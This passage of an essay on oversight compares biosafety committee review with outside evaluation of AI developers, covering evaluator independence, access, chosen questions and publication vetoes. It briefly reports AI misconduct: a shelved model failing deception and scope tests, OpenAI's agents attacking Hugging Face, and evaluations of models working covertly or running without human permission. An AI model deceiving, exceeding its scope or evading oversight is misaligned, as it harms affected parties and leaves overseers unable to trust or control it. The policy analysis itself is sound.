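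Withholding the model also hurt OpenAI less than it might have. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, so its customers still had a recent model. It also planned to train the underlying model further for later versions, so it did not lose everything it had spent. A company with no other new model to sell, and a competitor about to overtake it, would find it harder to keep to its standards.

OpenAI could make the decision more informative by publishing GPT-6 Astra's and GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests of deception and scope, along with the score required for release. If the released model scored well above that threshold and the shelved one clearly below it, outsiders would have some reason to think that OpenAI used the threshold to make both decisions. If the scores were close, outsiders would want to know why OpenAI approved one model and refused the other.

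## Information that does not come from the applicant

Outsiders judging OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra have to rely mostly on what OpenAI chose to tell them. A biosafety committee that has only the PI's protocol is in much the same position. Its members can judge the protocol independently and reach a conclusion the PI dislikes. But rereading the protocol can't give them independent information, which is evidence that the applicant neither produced nor selected.

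### Ten readers of the same protocol

Suppose a committee receives 1,000 protocols, and in 50 of them (5%) the PI has left out a fact that would change the decision, such as a second virus in the laboratory's freezer. If nothing in the protocol hints at the missing fact, even ten careful readers will miss all 50 cases. An inspector who visits the laboratories and finds the missing fact 60% of the time will catch 30 of them, leaving 20 undetected, or 2% of all protocols.

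Extra readers do help catch mistakes that are visible in the protocol. Suppose another 50 protocols each contain such a mistake, such as a containment level too low for the stated vector, and each reader has a 50% chance of spotting it.

| Who checks | Visible mistakes missed, out of 50 | Missing facts missed, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 25 | 50 |
| Three readers | About 6 | 50 |
| Ten readers | Almost none | 50 |
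| One reader and one inspector | 25 | 20 |

An institution should add reviewers if its principal investigators often choose the wrong containment level, and send someone to inspect the labs if they leave information out of their applications.

The 60% is an average, and the figure would be much lower for some facts. An inspector who opens the freezer can find an undeclared virus but can't see that a modified virus spreads more easily than its parent. A PI who deliberately hides something from the committee will probably hide it from the inspector too. Inspections are therefore best at catching honest omissions about the room and equipment.

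A good reviewer can sometimes get new information by asking for it, as METR did when its questions led Anthropic to correct a fact about its own training. The answer still comes from the applicant, but asking can reduce the applicant's control over the evidence. If a committee asks for every pilot result, the PI still produces the evidence but no longer selects it. If another laboratory repeats the experiments, the PI neither produces nor selects the evidence. Asking for every result takes much less work than repeating the experiments, and it is enough when the committee trusts the PI's experiments but worries that it has seen only the reassuring results.

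### What "independent" means in the NIH rules

Under the current Guidelines, the PI makes an "initial determination" of the required containment, and the IBC makes an "independent assessment" of the same question. On August 19, 2026, NIH published a draft policy to replace the Guidelines. In the draft, the PI makes an "initial risk assessment" and the IBC makes an "independent risk assessment".

The draft's new wording would require the PI and the committee to think more before choosing the containment. Both would have to consider the agent, what staff will do with it and how they have modified it. But the draft does not require the committee to get its facts from anyone except the PI, so the two could write separate assessments based on the same data.

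This matters most when a PI wants less containment than usual. For agents in risk groups 3 and 4, NIH would have to approve the first request. The committee's chair or biosafety officer would send NIH a description of the agent and the planned experiments, the committee's own risk assessment, and supporting documents such as "published or investigator-generated data" showing that the agent is weaker than its parent. The committee would judge the PI's data, and NIH would judge the data and the committee's assessment, but the PI might still be the only person who had tested the agent.

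Refusing the PI's own data would be unreasonable, since often nobody else has the weakened strain. But NIH could ask for a list of every experiment the PI ran on it, including the failures. This would take little effort and would address the problem of a PI running three tests and reporting only one pass.

The draft policy also omits the current advice on what animal evidence a committee should look for before lowering containment for the bird flu experiments. The draft requires enhanced level 3 conditions for these viruses, and NIH plans to put further information about such work in separate guidance. If the guidance also omits that advice, PIs who want lower containment will have more say over what counts as proof.

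It is unclear whether the draft makes lower containment easier or harder to get. According to NIH's table of the main changes (NIH, 2026), committees currently need NIH's approval to lower containment for any project. If so, the draft relaxes the rule by letting them decide for risk group 2 agents themselves. But the NIH Guidelines list lowering containment for certain experiments among a committee's own functions, so the draft may take away a decision that committees now make about some work with more dangerous agents.

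Once NIH had approved lower containment for a particular agent, it would publish the decision, and committees elsewhere could then approve the same lower level themselves. Later committees would therefore have a ruling to consult that their own applicants had not written. This is efficient, but if the first PI's data were misleading, every laboratory that relied on the ruling would be working with too little containment.

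NIH would also set the containment for new agents that the standard federal biosafety manual does not cover, including organisms that scientists have designed and viruses newly found in nature. The committee could add precautions but could not go below NIH's level. NIH already does this in part, since committees may not authorise experiments outside the Guidelines until it has set the containment. The main change under the draft is that the chair or biosafety officer, rather than the PI, would petition NIH.

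NIH may know things that a local committee does not, because it receives petitions and accident reports from many institutions. That helps if somebody has already worked with a similar organism. If nobody has, NIH will have little information besides the petition.

A separate federal policy covers proposals for research that could amount to dangerous gain-of-function work, which could give a biological agent harmful new properties. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in research rules, a single Independent Third-Party Review Body must review such a proposal before the government may fund it. But the PI and the institution's own reviewers write the full risk-benefit assessment and the plan for reducing the risk. The outside body's independence will therefore do little to reveal omissions unless the body also looks for its own evidence.

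### Inspections, minutes and incident reports

Other parts of the draft would add more information that does not come from the applicant. The current Guidelines require biosafety officers to inspect laboratories periodically to ensure that staff follow the standards. Under the draft, officers would also check that the equipment works and that staff meet the conditions of the committee's approval. An institution without a biosafety officer would have to assign these duties to another official.

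For the invented MYC protocol, somebody would therefore eventually check whether the centrifuge has sealed cups and whether staff work without needles. But the draft does not specify how often inspections must happen and, unlike the University of Alabama, it does not require one before approval. If the first inspection comes a year after approval, staff may have been using the wrong centrifuge all that time.

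The committee would be better informed when renewing an approval. Approvals would last at most three years, after which the PI would have to submit a new registration. The committee could then compare the PI's promises with up to three years of inspections and accidents.

NIH might learn less from its own inspections under the draft. The current Guidelines make NIH responsible for certifying level 4 laboratories, inspecting them periodically, and inspecting others when it thinks this necessary. The draft's list of NIH's duties does not mention inspections. Instead, NIH would approve a written assurance from each institution, valid for up to four years, that the institution will comply. Another federal programme would continue to oversee work with certain especially dangerous agents and toxins, but for other work NIH could receive more documents and make fewer visits.

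The draft would do more to open up records. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that NIH had already ordered committees to publish their future minutes. The draft would add a standard template and require institutions to keep the minutes online for at least five years. A committee that has never dealt with a particular vector could look up what containment other committees chose for it. Those committees may have relied on their own PIs, so agreement among them would not prove much, but if they disagreed, the committee would know to ask why.

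The public can currently get incident reports through a Freedom of Information Act request. Under the draft, an institution would have to tell NIH about a serious incident within 24 hours, or as soon as it found out, and send a full report within 30 days. It would also post every incident report online, even for minor incidents it did not have to report to NIH. NIH's *Draft Incident Reporting Template* (2026) asks for plain language where possible, and the institution would post NIH's final response alongside the report.

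With enough of these reports, a committee could check some of the claims PIs make about people. For example, a PI might write that a needle injury is very unlikely because the staff are trained. If similar laboratories with trained staff keep reporting needle injuries, the committee has a reason, independent of the PI, to doubt that claim.

However, most incident reports begin with the people who had the accident. A laboratory with no reports may be very safe or may not be reporting its accidents. Posting reports publicly could worsen underreporting, because a PI who expects to be embarrassed has a reason to decide that a spill was too small to count. The draft generally exempts minor spills of low-risk agents that staff cleaned up properly. A committee should be suspicious of a busy laboratory that never reports anything minor, and should not punish one that reports a lot.

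The draft would also partly address this by setting up a National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, to which institutions could send confidential reports of near-misses and procedural problems. NIH could not use these reports for enforcement unless the incident had released something into the environment or infected a laboratory worker. People are more likely to admit mistakes on those terms. But the centre would remove identifying details, so a committee could not look up its own applicant. And because reporting would be voluntary, the reports would be better evidence of how things go wrong than of how often they do.

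These provisions were proposals. NIH took comments on them until October 19, 2026, and said it might post the comments after reviewing them. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final policy in the fall of 2026, and under the draft, the policy would take effect six months after publication.

Some of the disagreement was visible before the draft came out. NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026), from a discussion with members of the American Society for Microbiology, records a suggestion to give biosafety officers more power and autonomy instead of requiring NIH's approval for certain experiments. The suggestion has some merit, because an officer can inspect the laboratory in person and NIH's staff usually can't. But an inspection won't settle doubts about how a new virus behaves, and NIH is more likely than the officer to have heard from someone who has worked with a related virus.

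NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) reports that representatives of Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of pathogen research, asked for a policy that applied to everyone, had legal force, and made transparency and public involvement central. The draft does much to increase transparency, but it is a condition of NIH funding, so a private laboratory without that funding could still ignore it.

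### Independent evidence about an AI model

An AI developer's reviewers can use similar kinds of evidence, but much of it still depends on the developer.

| Source | What it could reveal | What the developer must still provide |
|---|---|---|
| A complete log of tests | Failures missing from the risk report | The log, and records to check it against |
| Tests by a government institute | Dangers that the developer did not look for or report | Access to the unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards |
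| Incident records | What has already gone wrong | Nothing for harm that outsiders notice; records of internal incidents |
| Use of earlier models | How similar models behave outside tests | Nothing for public reports; usage data for rarer problems |
| Protected reports from staff | Evidence that managers did not pass on | No permission, if the law protects the staff |

A complete log would show every test that staff ran, the version of the model they tested, and the result, including tests they abandoned halfway. A reviewer could then tell whether a good score was the only result or the best of ten. The developer would still design and run the tests, so a log would not fix a test that passes most of the dangerous models.

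The reviewer would also need a way to tell whether the log is complete. Large tests use a lot of computing time, and the systems that allocate it usually keep records. A reviewer could pick 30 test runs at random from those records and look for them in the log. If staff had left 10% of the runs out of the log, the sample would include at least one of the omitted runs about 96% of the time. This check takes little work, but it requires access to the developer's systems.

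The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested several advanced AI models before their release. Government testers can choose their own tests, so they can look for dangers that the developer did not consider, and their results do not depend on which tests the developer chose to run or report.

An outside institute could help people judge OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra by running the same tests of deception and scope on that model and on GPT-6 Astra. People could then compare the two models without relying on OpenAI's own scores.

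Before a release, an institute needs the developer's help to test a model, because only the developer can supply the model and turn off its safeguards. The institute can choose what to test, but the developer can refuse the test unless the law requires access. A test without safeguards shows what the model could do, but not how often the version customers use would do the same.

After a release, the institute can test the public version without special permission, but the safeguards may hide some of what the model could do without them. The results also come too late to affect the decision to release.

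Incident records are most independent when someone outside the company has been harmed. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Hugging Face had good reason to run its own investigation. If a model misbehaves inside the company and staff stop it in time, outsiders may never hear of it unless the company tells them. A reviewer who sees only public incidents will therefore learn mainly about failures the company did not contain, and little about the near-misses that could have given an earlier warning.

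Evidence from earlier models is plentiful, and METR, for example, treated months of uneventful public use as a reason to think Claude Opus 4.6 was safe. But it is weaker evidence about rare disasters than the amount of use might suggest. Suppose a developer closely monitors a million tasks and sees no serious incident. The true rate could still be about three per million. At that rate, the next model would cause about 300 serious incidents if customers gave it 100 million tasks, even if it were no more dangerous than the old one. If the new model is more capable, the old record may not apply.

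Staff reports can reveal what the other sources miss, because an employee may know about a test that wasn't logged or a colleague's warning that never reached the board. Reviewers can't ask for a result unless they know it might exist, and an employee can tell them that it does. But employees will rarely risk their jobs to do this, so they need legal protection from retaliation and someone outside the management chain who will receive the report. An employee may also be mistaken or have a grudge, but a reviewer who doubts the report can still use it to ask the developer for a particular document.

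### When the applicant and the committee use the same AI tool

A PI can now use an AI tool to draft a protocol, and a busy committee can use one to review it. If both use the same tool, the committee may lose some of its independent judgement without noticing.

Suppose a tool misses a certain kind of hazard in 10% of the protocols where it occurs. If the PI relies on that tool and the committee relies on a different one that also misses 10%, but in unrelated cases, they will both miss the hazard 1% of the time. If they use the same tool and it makes the same mistake both times, they will both miss it 10% of the time. The real figure will probably be in between, since people will catch some of the tool's mistakes. Two tools from different companies may also miss the same hazards if they were trained on the same texts.

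AI drafting also weakens the warning sign that Ohio State relies on when it rejects vague lines about protective equipment. An AI tool can easily replace such a line with a detailed paragraph on gloves, masks and sealed centrifuge cups. The protocol then looks like the work of someone who understands the hazard, whether or not the PI does. It may also describe equipment that the laboratory doesn't have, because a tool without information about the laboratory will tend to describe a typical one.

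Committees can still use these tools. A tool that reads only the protocol may be good at catching visible mistakes, but it adds no outside information. It becomes more useful if the institution also gives it inspection reports, equipment lists, records of past incidents and the minutes of other committees, because it can then point out, for example, that a cabinet named in the protocol failed its last inspection. A committee could also require PIs to say which tool they used, and use a different one itself. Members could ask the PI to explain the main hazard aloud at the meeting, which would show whether the PI understands it.

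### Which checks are worth their cost

An institution can't afford to inspect every laboratory before every approval, and it shouldn't try. A check is worth doing if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent, which is the chance that the committee would otherwise miss a problem, times the chance that the check finds it, times the loss from missing it.

In the earlier example, the PI leaves out a decisive fact in 5% of protocols, and an inspection finds it 60% of the time. If missing such a fact leads to an average loss of $200,000, an inspection is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $200,000 = $6,000, so an institution should be willing to pay $3,000 for one. If the average loss is only $20,000, the inspection is worth $600, and the institution should skip it. At a price of $3,000, an inspection breaks even when the average loss is $100,000.

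These are averages over all missed facts, most of which never lead to an accident. If one in a hundred does, an average loss of $200,000 means $20 million per accident. That figure is far too high for most needle injuries and may be far too low for an outbreak. So the result depends heavily on the rare, very bad cases, which have the least data. An institution that leaves these cases out because it can't estimate them is in effect treating their cost as zero.

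An institution may also count only its own losses in the calculation. If it would bear $20,000 of a $200,000 loss and people outside would bear the rest, the inspection is worth $600 to the institution and $6,000 to everyone combined. The institution will sensibly decline an inspection that the public should want. This is a good argument for NIH to set a minimum inspection frequency for higher-risk laboratories, which the draft does not do.

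For the same reason, the first request to lower containment for an agent deserves extra scrutiny. An error that costs $20,000 at one laboratory would cost $400,000 if twenty laboratories relied on NIH's published ruling. With the same probabilities as before, a check on the first PI's data would be worth $12,000 instead of $600, enough to pay another laboratory to repeat at least a simple experiment.

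For low-risk work, the draft moves in the opposite direction and would allow delegated review, in which one member or a small group approves research for the whole committee. NIH describes the current rules as not permitting this, though the surveys found that many committees were doing something like it anyway. The draft would allow it for several classes of work, including well-characterised cell lines, genetically modified group 1 agents, unmodified group 2 agents, and vectors that carry low-risk genes and can neither replicate nor insert themselves into a cell's DNA.

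This looks like a good trade for work that really is low-risk. Suppose a full committee's review costs $1,000 more in members' time than one member's review. Suppose also that 1% of these protocols have a serious mistake that the one member would miss, that the rest of the committee would catch half of those mistakes, and that each uncaught mistake would cost $20,000. The full review then prevents an average loss of 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100 per protocol, a tenth of its extra cost. By delegating 30 such protocols, the institution would save $30,000 and accept $3,000 in expected losses. It could spend the savings on ten inspections of riskier laboratories, worth $6,000 each.

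The draft is also stricter than the current rules in one respect. At present, a PI can start some level 1 experiments on the day of filing. Under the draft, all covered work would need approval from at least one committee member before it began. A member reviewing alone could refer a difficult case to the full committee and would have to report every approval to it, but the work might start before the other members discussed it.

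However, the list of classes that a single member can approve includes research with unmodified group 2 agents, almost regardless of what the laboratory will do with them. Only giving them to human participants needs the full committee. A single member could therefore approve injecting animals with dengue virus, a group 2 agent, although this often calls for more containment than growing the virus in culture. Elsewhere, the draft tells committees to consider how staff will handle an agent. It would make sense to limit delegation to routine procedures as well as to familiar agents.

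When review is delegated, the PI's description also determines who reads the protocol. The MYC vector inserts itself into human DNA, so a protocol that uses it should go to the full committee. If the PI mistakenly described it as a vector that doesn't, a single member might approve the protocol. Suppose one delegated protocol in 200 is misclassified higher-risk work of this kind, with an average loss of $200,000. A $3,000 inspection that catches 60% of these cases would prevent an average loss of only $600 per protocol inspected, so inspecting every delegated protocol would be wasteful. But a biosafety officer could compare each protocol with the supplier's records and the vector map for perhaps $100. If this caught half of the misclassified protocols, it would prevent an average loss of $500 per protocol checked, five times its cost.

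## What makes an outside checker independent

An inspection is useful only if the inspector reports what they find. If the laboratory hired the inspector and can replace them next year, the inspector has a reason to overlook the wrong centrifuge. An applicant can influence an outside checker by selecting and paying the checker, limiting what the checker may see, setting the questions, or controlling what the checker publishes. Any one of these influences can make the checker useless. The best evidence for this comes from factories in India.

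### A trial with 473 factories

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants must have regular environmental audits, in which an auditor measures the plant's pollution and sends the results to the state regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of development programmes, the trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The new system applied to 233 of them, and the rest kept the old one.

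Under the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. The auditor's fee came from a central pool and did not depend on what the auditor reported. It covered the cost of measuring the pollution and left a modest profit. An independent agency then back-checked a random sample of plants by measuring the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accurate reports.

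Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings.

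Under the old system, a clean report gave the regulator almost no information about whether a plant exceeded the limit. Out of 100 plants, 59 exceeded it and auditors reported 7. Even if all 7 reports were correct, 52 of the 93 plants with clean reports were over the limit. That is 56%, close to the 59% rate among all plants. If the new system stopped 80% of those 52 plants from getting clean reports, about 10 would remain, and a plant with a clean report would have only about a 20% chance of exceeding the limit.

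The old system failed even though the plants controlled only the auditors' hiring and fees. Auditors could enter the plant, the rules specified what to measure, and the plant could not keep the report from the regulator. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the problem was not that Gujarat had dishonest auditors.

An auditor might file a false report to keep a client. Suppose an auditor makes $2,000 a year from a plant and expects to keep it as a client for five years. If an honest report would lose the client, it would cost the auditor $10,000. If there is a 1% chance that anybody checks the report, the penalty for a false one would have to exceed $1 million to make honesty more profitable. With a 20% chance, the penalty would only have to exceed $50,000. If somebody other than the plant assigns the auditors, an honest report costs them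 nothing, and even a small penalty is enough.

Duflo and her colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the central pool, the back-checks or the bonus. Back-checks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney and expect a similar number. They would work for some of what AI developers and PIs report, such as a test score or the presence of a sealed centrifuge. They would be less useful for checking a claim that a developer has thought of every important route to harm, since two honest experts might disagree. The reports in Gujarat also went to a regulator that could punish a plant, which gave plants a reason to pollute less once the auditors started reporting truthfully.

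### Colleagues, neighbours and hired committees

An IBC consists largely of the applicant's colleagues. NIH bars members from reviewing projects they work on or have a financial interest in, but lets them review projects run by a friend or their head of department. Members who run laboratories also submit their own protocols, so a colleague whose project they delay may later review theirs. This can make members lenient even if nobody asks for a favour. At Virginia Tech, the chair had a lot to lose because he had to correct senior researchers while he was seeking tenure, but the NIH rule did not count this as a conflict of interest.

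The two members from outside the institution should reduce this problem, but the institution selects them, and they are often scientists themselves. A research background has advantages. At Columbia, a community member with experience of clinical research asked how a laboratory would keep two coronaviruses apart. A scientist from elsewhere can understand a protocol without relying on the PI's colleagues to explain it, but may share their belief that the research is worth some risk to the neighbours. A neighbour without scientific training may not share that belief, but will usually have to ask the scientists whether an answer is any good. An institution could appoint one of each.

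Some institutions hire a company to run their institutional biosafety committee (IBC), particularly for gene-transfer trials. The committee's members don't work with the applying doctor or need that doctor's vote for promotion. But the company's income depends on the sites it reviews, and a site that finds it slow or demanding can switch to a competitor. Gujarat's plants hired their auditors in much the same way.

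This doesn't prove that commercial committees are lenient. A hospital wants a quick approval, but it also has patients and staff to protect, and a company that reviews trials for hundreds of hospitals could lose many of them after one scandal. The auditors in Gujarat had much less to fear. A site might also choose a commercial committee because it knows more about gene therapy than anyone local. NIH could use back-checks to find out whether commercial committees are more lenient. It could pick a random sample of approvals by commercial and local committees and pay other experts to review those trials again, with access to the site. If commercial committees missed more than local ones, sites should stop choosing their own reviewer.

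Boston has a reviewer that the applicant doesn't choose. The Boston Public Health Commission, the city's health department, requires laboratories at biosafety levels 3 and 4 to get a city permit, and a separate city biosafety committee advises the commission. A university can't replace this committee with a friendlier one, and the committee's members don't attend faculty meetings with the principal investigator.

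A committee can be independent of the applicant and still rely on the applicant for information. In 2022, scientists at Boston University were widely criticised for combining the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The university replied that its own institutional biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had approved the research. The second approval is some reassurance that the first was not just a favour to colleagues. But if both bodies relied on the same description of the work, neither approval is much evidence that the description was complete. The city's review would be a stronger independent check if its committee also inspected the laboratory and asked for the results of earlier experiments.

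### Eight arrangements with AI developers

AI developers have used outside evaluators for years but have only recently begun to let them work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as people with access comparable to an employee's, who can observe models during training, follow decisions and speak directly to staff. With that access, they could check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on September 12, 2026, to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

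Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on October 15. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting company. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. The table compares these arrangements with METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports earlier in the year.

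| Checker | Who selects and pays | What the checker may see | Who sets the questions | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's reviews for Anthropic, early 2026 | Anthropic selects; METR takes no payment | Unpublished documents and answers to METR's questions | METR, about a report that Anthropic wrote | Anthropic may redact or veto |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October | Anthropic selects; METR takes no payment | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, with three exceptions | METR | METR; Anthropic may redact narrow categories |
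| SecureBio for Anthropic | Anthropic selects | What Anthropic provides | Limited to one chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture for Anthropic | Anthropic selects and pays | Not settled when announced | Limited to agreed subjects, such as safeguards | Not settled when announced |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | OpenAI selects | Selected models and records; approved staff | Limited to four agreed claims | Apollo; OpenAI may redact confidential material |
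| METR inside OpenAI | OpenAI selects; METR takes no payment | Models and records from one training run | METR, within that run | OpenAI's standard practice is to redact confidential material |
| Transluce for OpenAI | OpenAI selects | Selected models, tests and documents; approved staff | Limited to the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing public about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire inside OpenAI | OpenAI selects | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Limited to monitoring and improving training | Goodfire publishes findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

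METR has the best terms in the table at Anthropic and much narrower ones at OpenAI, although its funding is the same in both cases. A reader who sees METR's name on a report therefore has to look up the terms under which METR wrote it.

### An evaluator that takes no money

METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic therefore can't threaten to withhold a fee. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*.

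The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that some critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, also have doubts about METR because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. People who have worked together and share a worldview may trust each other too easily, as colleagues on an IBC may. However, METR has repeatedly told Anthropic that its evidence was weak, so the ties can't have completely stopped it from criticizing the company.

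METR also depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models. Only the developer can grant that access, and an evaluator can't do much of its work without it. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has an incentive to soften its findings, as Gujarat's auditors did, even if the developer pays it nothing. A developer can also reward a friendly evaluator with better access than other evaluators get.

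Accenture's position is closer to that of the auditors in Gujarat. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and Accenture is also a business partner that makes money by helping companies adopt AI. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this kind of capacity. A critical report could therefore lose Accenture other business as well as the evaluation contract.

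More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter on the day Anthropic announced the partnership. According to the Straits Times, the letter called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, evaluators should not be owned or governed by AI companies, have other significant commercial business with those companies, or accept any reward that depends on their findings.

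Accenture appears to meet the first of these conditions but would struggle to meet the second. The third, a rule against contingent payment, is weaker than it looks, because a contract can set the same fee for a good report and a bad one while everyone understands that a bad report will make the next contract less likely. The rule would be more effective if somebody other than the developer decided whether to renew the contract.

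Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It says it is paying Accenture because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from the government or a common pool. But Gujarat changed how auditors were chosen as well as how they were paid. If developers all paid into a pool but each still chose its own evaluator, evaluators would still have a reason to please them. A government agency could instead assign evaluators at random from a list of qualified ones. The list would be short for now because few organisations can do the work, and some of those would have conflicts of interest with particular developers. Even a random choice between two evaluators would reduce a developer's influence, as long as the developer couldn't reject the one assigned.

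Goodfire's case shows that an evaluator may also have something to gain from a developer besides fees. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it would be worth more on its own. That refusal suggests that Goodfire isn't simply looking for a buyer. But the work OpenAI describes, mostly helping its own researchers improve training, looks more like consulting than an audit. OpenAI may well need that help, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI's decisions.

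### What an evaluator gets to see

Six METR staff now have office space and company computers at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that employees may otherwise share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

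The exception for customer data is easy to defend, and METR can probably judge most risks without that data. The exception for architecture could matter more. METR already had doubts about how much a model's written reasoning reveals, and an evaluator would want to know if a new design let a model do more of its thinking without writing it down. Anthropic worries about leaks, because an evaluator may also work with its competitors. Clubic reports that the company generally intends to share architectural details, with internal approval, when Anthropic itself decides the need is great enough.

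OpenAI gives its evaluators only partial access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise to give them some of the resources its own researchers use, including versions of models saved during training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each evaluator's access depends on its task. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and chooses which staff Apollo may speak with.

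The choice of which staff to interview could matter more than the choice of documents, because employees can point out a document that the evaluator didn't know to ask for. Suppose that 100 employees work on a model and 5 of them know about a serious problem. An evaluator who interviews 10 employees at random has a 42% chance of reaching at least one of the five. With 30 interviews, the chance is 84%. If the company picks the 10, the chance could be zero, even if the company isn't hiding anything. Managers will naturally suggest the people who designed the safety tests, who may be the least likely to have noticed what the tests miss.

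Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee worried about a test result would therefore have to assume that the company will find out about the conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, also pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which are useful because staff wrote them before they knew an evaluator would ask.

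OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A first agreement with an unfamiliar organisation can reasonably be cautious, but Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and employees don't normally need the company's permission to talk to colleagues.

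Time also limits what evaluators can learn. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Mother Jones reports that they had two days at the company at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, and an evaluator with good access for that long may learn more than one with perfect access for six days. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks, although the two organisations intend to do a longer one in early 2027.

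### Choosing the question

The NIH Guidelines, not the principal investigator, set the questions an institutional biosafety committee must decide. In AI, the developer and the evaluator usually negotiate which questions the evaluator will answer.

At OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work covertly against the company, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are worth testing, and they are specific enough that Apollo could find one of them false. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledged in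 a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower.

According to thezvi, none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This gap is important because Apollo could answer all four questions correctly and in OpenAI's favour while staff elsewhere at OpenAI released a model without the tests that its policy requires. An evaluator who could choose the question might have started by checking whether OpenAI keeps those commitments.

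A developer acting in good faith can still pick an unhelpful question. It will tend to ask about dangers it already takes seriously, and it has probably taken the most precautions against those. So an evaluator should have some time to pursue its own questions. If OpenAI had reserved one week in six for Transluce to do this, the main assessment would have taken a little longer, but Transluce could have looked for problems OpenAI hadn't thought of.

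METR had more control in a project that covered several companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside those companies could have started running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It tested models that the companies shared, and designed the exercise so that METR could repeat it at regular intervals instead of waiting for a release. A developer has less opportunity to choose a convenient moment for an evaluation if it knows the evaluator will return every few months regardless of release plans.

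### A veto that nobody used

When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in early 2026, Anthropic had a general right to veto publication, which METR disclosed in an appendix. Anthropic could also redact sensitive information, but METR could then say that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic redacted nothing and allowed METR to publish its finding that the evidence in the risk report was inadequate.

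Anthropic deserves credit for letting a critical review appear, but a veto can affect a report even if it is never used. A reviewer who wants to publish may soften a sentence or leave out a doubtful criticism, leaving the developer nothing to veto. Readers can't tell from the published review whether this happened. METR's review was blunt, which suggests that METR didn't hold back much, but the same veto might have had more effect on an evaluator with less money or a weaker reputation.

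METR was also free to say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report, which made the veto less dangerous. Suppose an evaluator carries out ten reviews, two of them unfavourable, and the developer blocks those two. If nobody knows they existed, the public sees eight reviews, all favourable. If the public knows the evaluator started ten, it can ask what happened to the other two.

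Under the October arrangement, Anthropic gave up the veto over METR's reports. It can still require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can tell the public whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what it removed. This is a good compromise because Anthropic can protect a secret, but METR can tell people something is wrong if the company uses secrecy to hide an embarrassing result.

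SecureBio has less freedom than some other evaluators because it needs Anthropic's approval before publishing its review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic says that new evaluators have less access and fewer publication rights until they show they can keep information safe, and that it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a sensible reason to protect confidential information, but it may also make SecureBio more cautious about criticizing Anthropic.

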